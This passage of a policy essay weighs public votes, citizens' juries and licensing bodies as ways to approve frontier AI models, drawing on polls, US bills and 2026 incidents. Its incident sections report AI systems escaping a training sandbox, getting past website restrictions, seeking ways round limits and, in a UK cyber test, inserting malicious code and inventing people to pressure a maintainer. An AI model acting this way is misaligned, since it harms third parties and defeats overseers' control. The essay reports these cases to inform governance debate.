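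The federal government is a more serious threat to local vetoes. President Donald Trump has said that communities that reject data centres will "end up being backwards and poor". Reason points out that Congress has overridden local zoning before, in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which limits towns' power to keep out mobile-phone masts. Congress could do the same for data centres if it decided they were vital to national security, but by August it had passed no law on them.

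### A vote on a building is not a vote on a model

Even where their veto holds, residents decide only whether a company may build on a particular site. They can't require it to test a model or stop it from releasing one it trained elsewhere. If many communities refused, computing power might become scarcer and AI development might slow, but residents would have no say over which models companies dropped.

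Many voters may not have been thinking about AI models. Bernard writes that opposition to AI itself motivates some activists, but that state bills almost never mention it. They deal with electricity bills, water, noise and the cost of clearing an abandoned site. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could reasonably vote against a data centre next door, so we can't treat 40 local defeats as evidence that people want to stop frontier models.

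A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt the construction of AI data centres nationwide until Congress had adopted comprehensive AI safety laws and broad protections for workers. Construction could resume once those laws existed, and nobody would have to vote on each new model unless the laws required it.

### Green's proposal for government algorithms

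The most developed proposal for democratic approval of AI applies only to the government's own use of it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) starts with a review of 41 policies that require a person to check an algorithm's decisions. Green found that people generally can't do this well. They tend to trust bad advice or override good advice, and judging a prediction can be harder than making one. The policies also make a flawed algorithm look acceptable and let officials blame the caseworker or judge who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

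Green proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in a written report before using it for high-stakes decisions. The report would first have to show that the use crosses no "red line", such as police face recognition, which he thinks governments should ban however accurate it becomes. It would then have to address how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how reliable the algorithm is.

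| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable algorithm | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only if research shows that it helps |
| Unreliable algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only if research shows that it helps | People alone |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also test how well the two perform together. Green suggests testing this first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm. For example, a welfare office that wants a model to flag doubtful claims would have to show that staff who see the flags make better decisions than staff who don't, as well as that the model is accurate.

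The second stage is approval. For city departments, Green proposes requiring the council to vote for an algorithm before a department can use it. This procedure is based on the surveillance approval law in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

The proposal would have state and federal agencies follow the procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes its plan, takes public comments and explains how the final version responds to them. A court can reject a plan if the agency ignored important comments. This is much weaker than public approval, because no elected body votes on the plan, and an agency that answered every objection properly could go ahead even if most commenters were opposed.

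Green's plan would affect frontier models only when a government agency wanted to use one. A city council could stop its housing department from buying a chatbot, but the developer could still sell the same chatbot to everyone else. The plan may still matter to developers that want government customers. Its narrow scope also makes review more practical, because judging one use in one department is much easier than judging everything a general-purpose model could do.

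### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Under the proposal, the ban would stay until there is broad scientific consensus that people can develop such AI safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed the statement, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who developed modern AI.

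The public would have to approve a system before a company built it, much earlier than under most other proposals. This would also cover internal use, which a vote on release would miss. If nobody organised a vote, the ban would continue, whereas under the bills before Congress, inaction would favour the developer.

But the statement does not explain whose agreement is needed or how to measure it. Suppose that 60% of Americans wanted to lift the ban, most Europeans wanted to keep it and nobody had asked people in India. One reader could call that strong public buy-in in the country where the leading companies are, and another could say that most of the world had not consented. Leaving out such details can help a campaign attract signatories who would disagree about them, but the statement has no legal effect, and a government would have to settle them before writing a law.

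### Juries, licences and legislative votes

Other designs differ mainly in who would decide. A citizens' jury would resemble a Danish consensus conference, except that its members would be chosen at random and would give a verdict on a model. They might spend several weekends studying the developer's safety case, question the company's staff and critics, and then vote on whether to recommend release. The verdict would bind the developer only if a law made it binding or the company had agreed in advance to follow it. A jury that only advised would be near the bottom of the ranking in *Democratic AI is Possible*.

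A licensing body could include members of the public alongside experts. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed in 2023 that an independent body license advanced AI models, but their outline did not reserve seats for the public. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority already includes both groups. It licenses fertility clinics and embryo research, and doing this work without a licence is a crime. By law, doctors and scientists in the field cannot chair the authority or make up most of its members. Ministers appoint the lay members, though, so voters have only indirect influence over them.

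A legislature could also vote on each model, as a city council votes on each surveillance technology. This would give elected representatives the most direct control. No detailed plan for such a vote seems to have much support in Congress. Even the strictest of the main bills there would leave the decision to the Secretary of Commerce.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what | When | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
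| Green, for cities | Elected council | A department's use of an algorithm | Before use | No use without a yes vote |
| Green, for state and federal agencies | The agency, after public comment | The same | Before use | Courts can check that it answered the comments |
| Superintelligence statement | The public and scientists, by an unspecified method | Lifting a ban on superintelligence | Before development | None unless governments adopt it |
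| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | Congress | AI safety laws and protections for workers | Before construction of AI data centres resumes | The moratorium lasts until the laws pass |
| Citizens' jury | Residents chosen by lot | A model's release | Before release | Advice, unless a law or contract makes it binding |
| Licensing body with lay members | Appointed board | A developer's or model's licence | Before training or release | No licence, no release |

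### Do people want approval before release?

In surveys, large majorities support checks on AI before release, though pollsters rarely specify who would do the checking. In January 2025, YouGov asked 2,344 British adults whether they would support a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them, and 87% said yes. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI, commissioned the survey. Few people would say no to a question like this, because it mentions a benefit and no drawbacks.

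Gallup's spring 2025 survey of 3,128 American adults is more informative because its question included a downside of regulation. Respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose to keep the rules. People may still underestimate the downside of slower development, since they can't easily tell which medicines or services would arrive later.

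The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults to accompany its statement. In it, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. That figure includes both people who might approve once scientists were satisfied and people who would keep the ban whatever the evidence.

In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in late 2024, and 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. Someone could support this power to revoke permission and still favor letting companies release models without asking first.

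We can't tell from these answers how many people want to vote on a model themselves, or want their representatives to. Someone who wants proof of safety may prefer that experts judge the proof, as they do for medicines. The surveys were also done before the fights over data centres became national news. Reason notes that a year before its article, Americans with an opinion on data centres were evenly split, and that large majorities now oppose having them nearby. In an October 2026 poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new ones. Opinion on approving models could have moved just as quickly, in either direction.

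## Would public sign-off work for frontier AI models?

Large majorities in surveys want someone to check AI models before release. Whether a public vote could do this depends on the conditions that helped approval procedures work elsewhere. The technology must have a chokepoint, a point at which someone can block it, and a body must have the legal power to block it there. That body also needs reliable information, enough staff to check compliance, and the power to withdraw its approval later. In the United States, a model that runs on its developer's servers meets more of these conditions than one whose weights the developer has published, or one that only the developer's staff use.

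| Condition | Model on the developer's servers | Published weights | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Yes, for companies within reach of the law | Only until publication | Yes, but outsiders may not know that use has begun |
| Legal power to refuse | Proposed, not yet law | Proposed, not yet law | Proposed, not yet law |
| Reliable information | Partial, because tests miss some behaviour | Worse, because users can change the model | Mostly held by the developer |
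| Staff to check compliance | A few government testers and private auditors | Nobody can watch every copy | Mostly the developer's own staff |
| Power to revoke | Can work within days | None over existing copies | Works only if someone outside learns of the problem |

### Is there a point where someone can stop a model?

Frontier models, like Austria's single nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, can be controlled at a small number of points, because few companies can build them and a company that hosts a model can cut off all its customers at once.

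The US government took advantage of this in June 2026. An executive order that month created voluntary reviews but gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). But soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department put export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a related model for selected customers. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the models' vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The controls lasted at least 16 days. The department lifted them on 30 June after a national security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day.

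The government therefore already has a way to suspend a hosted model, much as some cities without an approval law shut down licence-plate readers. But the executive made this decision alone, and an unnamed official gave the press the reason. A public procedure would have been slower, but the department would have had to defend its reasons at a hearing.

No government can recall published weights, so a vote would have to come before publication to be useful. Voters or officials would also have to consider how other people might modify the model. Developers of open models that work with proteins can leave dangerous data out of training as a safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that this worked but might not survive fine-tuning, which is further training that anyone with the weights can do. A deciding body could reasonably let a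 company host a model but forbid it to publish the weights.

Hosted models can change after the vote too, if the developer retrains them or loosens their safety filters. Fable 5 has filters that Mythos 5 lacks, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. An approval would have to cover both the model and its filters, and require a new decision when either changes substantially, much as Seattle's law does for surveillance tools.

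National approval also leaves out many of the people at risk. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics in June, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records. Australians would have had no say in an American vote, and an American body voting in August would not have known about the incident.

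### Who could legally say no?

A city council can refuse its own police a camera or a drone because residents dislike it. A frontier developer is a private company, so a government needs a law before it can forbid the company to sell a model. The law has to set out the grounds for refusal, and the company can challenge a decision in court. A court would probably expect a better reason than public dislike for keeping a company's product off the market.

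No American state has passed a law requiring public approval before deployment. California, New York and Illinois rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. A Senate draft bill from September would have let the federal government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

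Two proposals from early December go further than the summer's bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and public use. Neither would override stronger state laws.

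A more radical bill, the Ban Superintelligence Act, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, according to Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026).

The MONITOR Act, like an approval law, would require someone to agree before anything could go ahead. But in all three proposals officials would decide, and the public would influence the decision only by electing the politicians who wrote the law and chose the officials.

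### What would the deciding body know?

City councils often relied on what the police told them about a tool, but AI developers may not know themselves what a new model will do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. When OpenAI let a limited group use it internally under monitoring, the model behaved in ways the company's tests had not caught. Earlier models had usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it.

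OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on these failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then restored limited access. Even an honest impact report would have missed this behaviour if it had been written before anyone had used the model.

AISI says tests for misalignment, here meaning a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions, are "still nascent". It is harder to find out whether a model will misbehave than whether it could. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Austrians voting on Zwentendorf could look at how reactors had performed in other countries, but a new frontier model has no such record.

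A deciding body could still get some independent evidence in time. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute tested the alignment of Anthropic models, including an early, pre-release version of Opus 4.5. Results from an early version might not fully apply to the final one, so the body would need to know what the developer had changed since the test.

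Checking models also takes a lot of work. After an incident in its own testing in July, AISI searched about 40,000 old transcripts, with close to four million messages, for similar behaviour, iTnews reports. After three incidents in which models broke into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend.

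Six large companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), but the accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). A company could also replace an auditor that found too many problems, and Anthropic's draft bill has the same weakness. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wants a law requiring "truly independent" monitors inside the companies.

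### When things went wrong in 2026

Most proposals for public approval apply to a model's release, but several of the most worrying incidents of 2026 happened before release. On 20 September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from a training environment that should have been offline. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, so the model kept running until a person halted it two and a half hours later.

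A vote on release could not have prevented this, because OpenAI was still training the model. The company then decided not to resume training that model, so there would never have been a vote on it. A rule about how to isolate models during training, with regular tests of the shutdown system, would have been more likely to prevent it.

The UK test in July is a more awkward case for supporters of public approval, because a government body, AISI, was looking for the same risks that a public vote would need to consider. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access and turning off some safety filters to find the limits of their abilities. In 10 runs, AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software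 project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). The rate could differ in ordinary use, because AISI had set up some of the tasks incorrectly, so that the model thought it could not solve them by permitted means. The runs were also not independent, since later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

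The actions began on 25 July, but AISI's security team did not notice them until 28 July. It then stopped all the runs within an hour. Even an expert public body can lose track of what a model is doing, and the tests needed for an impact report can put people at risk.

A vote on general release would not have covered this use of Mythos 5, because Anthropic offered the model by invitation only. A law could require a vote before anyone outside the company used a model, but it would probably have to exempt safety testers, because voters would need their test results.

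OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that as models become more capable, the risks of developing and testing them inside the company also grow. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI's employees decided how to test and supervise the unreleased model whose agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July. The public can't vote on each of these decisions, because staff have to make many of them within hours. But legislators could vote on general rules for internal use, such as how quickly a company must report an incident, and give inspectors the right to check compliance.

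Some problems do surface at release. On 28 September OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". If OpenAI had decided to go ahead, a public body could have stopped the model in time, but only if the researchers' concerns had reached it.

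### A timetable for GPT-6 Astra

Suppose the United States had required public approval for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that the model, then unreleased, might meet its threshold for "Critical" cybersecurity capability. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched it by 11 September, at most 24 days later. Suppose also that OpenAI had filed a complete impact report on 18 August, the law required 30 days' notice, and the deciding body took two weeks after the hearing to ask for changes and vote.

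| Date in 2026 | Step under the approval procedure | What OpenAI actually did |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Impact report filed, notice period begins | Described Astra as an upcoming model |
| 11 September | Day 24 of the procedure | Had launched GPT-6 Astra by this date |
| 17 September | Hearing | GPT-6 Astra already in public use |
| 28 September | Changes under discussion | Delayed GPT-6.1 Astra |
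| 1 October | Vote | Ended a pause in training its most capable models |
| 5 November | Day 35 after the vote | Announced GPT-6 Cyber |
| 30 December | Review after 90 days | |

The vote would have come 44 days after the filing and at least 20 days after the actual launch. This timetable is fairly optimistic. If the body had ordered an independent investigation as long as METR's, it would have had no results before 13 October, even if the investigators had started on the first day.

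A delay of a few weeks might be acceptable for one model, but frequent releases are a greater difficulty. OpenAI was already considering releasing a successor three days before the vote. If it had filed a report on GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, the vote on that model would have been on 11 November, after the announcement of GPT-6 Cyber. The body would have had overlapping procedures for a single company. An annual review like San Diego's would have covered GPT-6 Astra in October 2027, when few people might still be using the model.

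San Francisco's record gives a rough idea of how many decisions a thinly staffed body can manage. The city approved 53 surveillance policies between July 2021 and August 2024, about 1.4 a month, with one employee assigned to the law. Anthropic and OpenAI released at least five models between April and early November 2026 (Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Mythos 5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber), some of them only to selected customers. A body working at San Francisco's pace could have kept up with that rate of about 0.7 a month. If all six companies in the White House accord released models at the same rate, there would be about 2.1 a month, and the backlog would grow by eight or nine models a year.

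The comparison has serious limits. San Francisco's figure measures how many policies the city finished, not how long each one took, and a frontier model is much harder to assess than a security camera. But a developer that could not sell a model until the vote would have a stronger reason to file on time than San Francisco's departments had, and the law could require it to pay a fee to fund more reviewers.

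### Four ways to divide the decision

The public or its representatives could vote on each model, or they could vote on general limits and leave decisions on individual models to someone else. A legislature could also set up a licensing agency, or a regulator could take advice from a citizens' jury.

| Design | Chokepoint | Legal power | Information | Staff | Power to revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
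| Legislature votes on each model | Usually release | Strong | Weak without an agency to test models | Few technical experts | Requires another vote |
| Legislature votes on capability thresholds or permitted uses | Any stage named in the law | Strong | Needs tests that show when a model crosses a threshold | Needs an agency to apply the rules | Can follow from a breach, if someone detects it |
| Licensing agency | Training, internal use or release | Strong within its mandate | Can demand tests and records | Good if well funded | Quick for hosted models |
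| Citizens' jury advising a regulator | None of its own | None | Good on a limited question | Depends on the regulator | Can only recommend |

**A vote on each model** would be hard for Congress. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overrule an official's decision only by passing a law, which needs both chambers and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. Congress could still ban new models by default and pass a short law to approve each one. Any delay would then amount to a refusal, and a few members could hold up a model to win something unrelated. Popular votes would be slower still, since even Switzerland normally holds national votes on at most four days a year.

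With **votes on thresholds or uses**, the public would make fewer decisions, and those decisions would depend more on values. For example, a legislature might forbid the release of any model that can carry out a major cyberattack without human help, and separately forbid the use of AI to decide prison sentences. An agency would then test each model against the first rule and investigate breaches of the second. The law could also cover internal use by requiring stronger security once a model crossed a threshold in training.

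Such rules can become outdated, as the Swiss moratorium did when plant breeders started using CRISPR. The Ban Superintelligence Act would let a secretary define "advanced" AI and adjust the definition as the technology changes. This would keep the law current but give an official the most important decision. A legislature could instead vote on the agency's proposed thresholds every year, and the old ones would stay in force until it voted.

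**A licensing agency** would be best placed to get information and act on it quickly. It could inspect training, set conditions for internal use and suspend a licence without waiting for a vote. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Department's testing centre could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. But most of the bill's measures would start only 18 months after passage, a delay that Hashim and colleagues complain about. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start around July 2028. By comparison, OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6 Astra close to release within six weeks.

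The public would have little influence over such an agency unless the law clearly limited its discretion. The legislature could require the agency to publish its reasons, hold hearings on major decisions and return for a new mandate every few years.

**A citizens' jury** that worked like a Danish consensus conference would also be too slow to review every model. It would be better suited to a question that applies to many models, such as how much extra risk of a cyberattack people would accept for faster medical research. The law could require the regulator to wait for the jury's report and to give reasons for rejecting any part of it, two duties the Danish parliament never had.

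Votes on thresholds and a licensing agency would probably work best together, because the legislature would decide which risks were unacceptable and the agency would have the time and access to find out which models posed them. A jury could help the legislature choose the thresholds. A vote on each model looks most like a city's approval law but would probably be the hardest of the four options to run well.

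### Delay and foreign competition

Developers can fairly object that delay has drawbacks for everyone. It can even make people less safe if the model could help companies find and repair software flaws. The deciding body could allow limited access for this kind of work while it considers a general release. Anthropic voluntarily provided such limited access with Mythos Preview.

Supporters of strict approval can reply that an approval body can reverse a mistaken refusal, but it can't recall a dangerous model that people have already downloaded. This is a good argument for being much stricter about published weights. It is weaker for hosted models, which developers can withdraw, though possibly after some harm has occurred.

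Another worry is that foreign companies would overtake those that had to wait. If all work stopped during a 44-day delay in release, a developer with a six-month lead would lose about a quarter of it. But the developer could keep training its next model during the procedure, so it would mainly lose sales. Those sales help pay for research, and the loss would add up if every version had to wait. Rules that slowed training would shorten the lead more.

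A country could require foreign companies to get the same approval before selling to its residents, as China does, though this would not stop people from downloading published weights. An agreement among several governments would deal with more of the problem. The Paris Call, which the United States and China did not sign, falls far short of such an agreement.

### Secrecy and public expertise

A hearing could reveal trade secrets or help attackers, so some secrecy is necessary, but it can favour insiders. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies had seen the unpublished federal framework for testing models, while open-source developers had mostly been left out. Stan also reports that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published.

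A deciding body could publish the rules, the types of tests and the overall results, but keep the details of attacks secret. Some elected members could read the full results in private. The body might still hide embarrassing facts by calling them security risks, so an independent official should be able to check what it withholds.

Experts may also doubt that voters could judge a safety case. Most voters probably couldn't, and neither could most legislators. But experts can't settle the whole question either. After its July test, AISI could not say how likely such behaviour was in other settings. Someone still has to decide whether to accept a risk like this, as San Diego's council did with its cameras, and technical training gives no one a special right to decide for everyone else. But voters need a clear account of what the experts know and where they disagree.

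### Capture and false reassurance

A licensing system could end up serving the companies it is meant to control. Large developers can afford lawyers and long tests, while a small company might run out of money before it got a licence. The large companies would also know the reviewers best. A law could reduce this risk by applying only to the most capable models, and by having the regulator choose the auditors and pay them from fees charged to developers.

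Politicians can capture a regulator too. The FRONTIER Act protects against this with published orders and a right to go to court, which would be just as useful in a licensing system.

Critics on the other side fear that approval would make a dangerous model look safe. Opponents of police surveillance raise a similar concern about approval laws. The fear may be justified, because a body that relied on OpenAI's existing tests could have approved the company's long-running model without learning of its worst behaviour.

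The law could limit this effect by giving each approval an expiry date and treating it as permission rather than proof of safety. It could also keep the developer responsible for any harm. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Approval should not cancel that liability, because voters will usually know less about a model than the company that built it.
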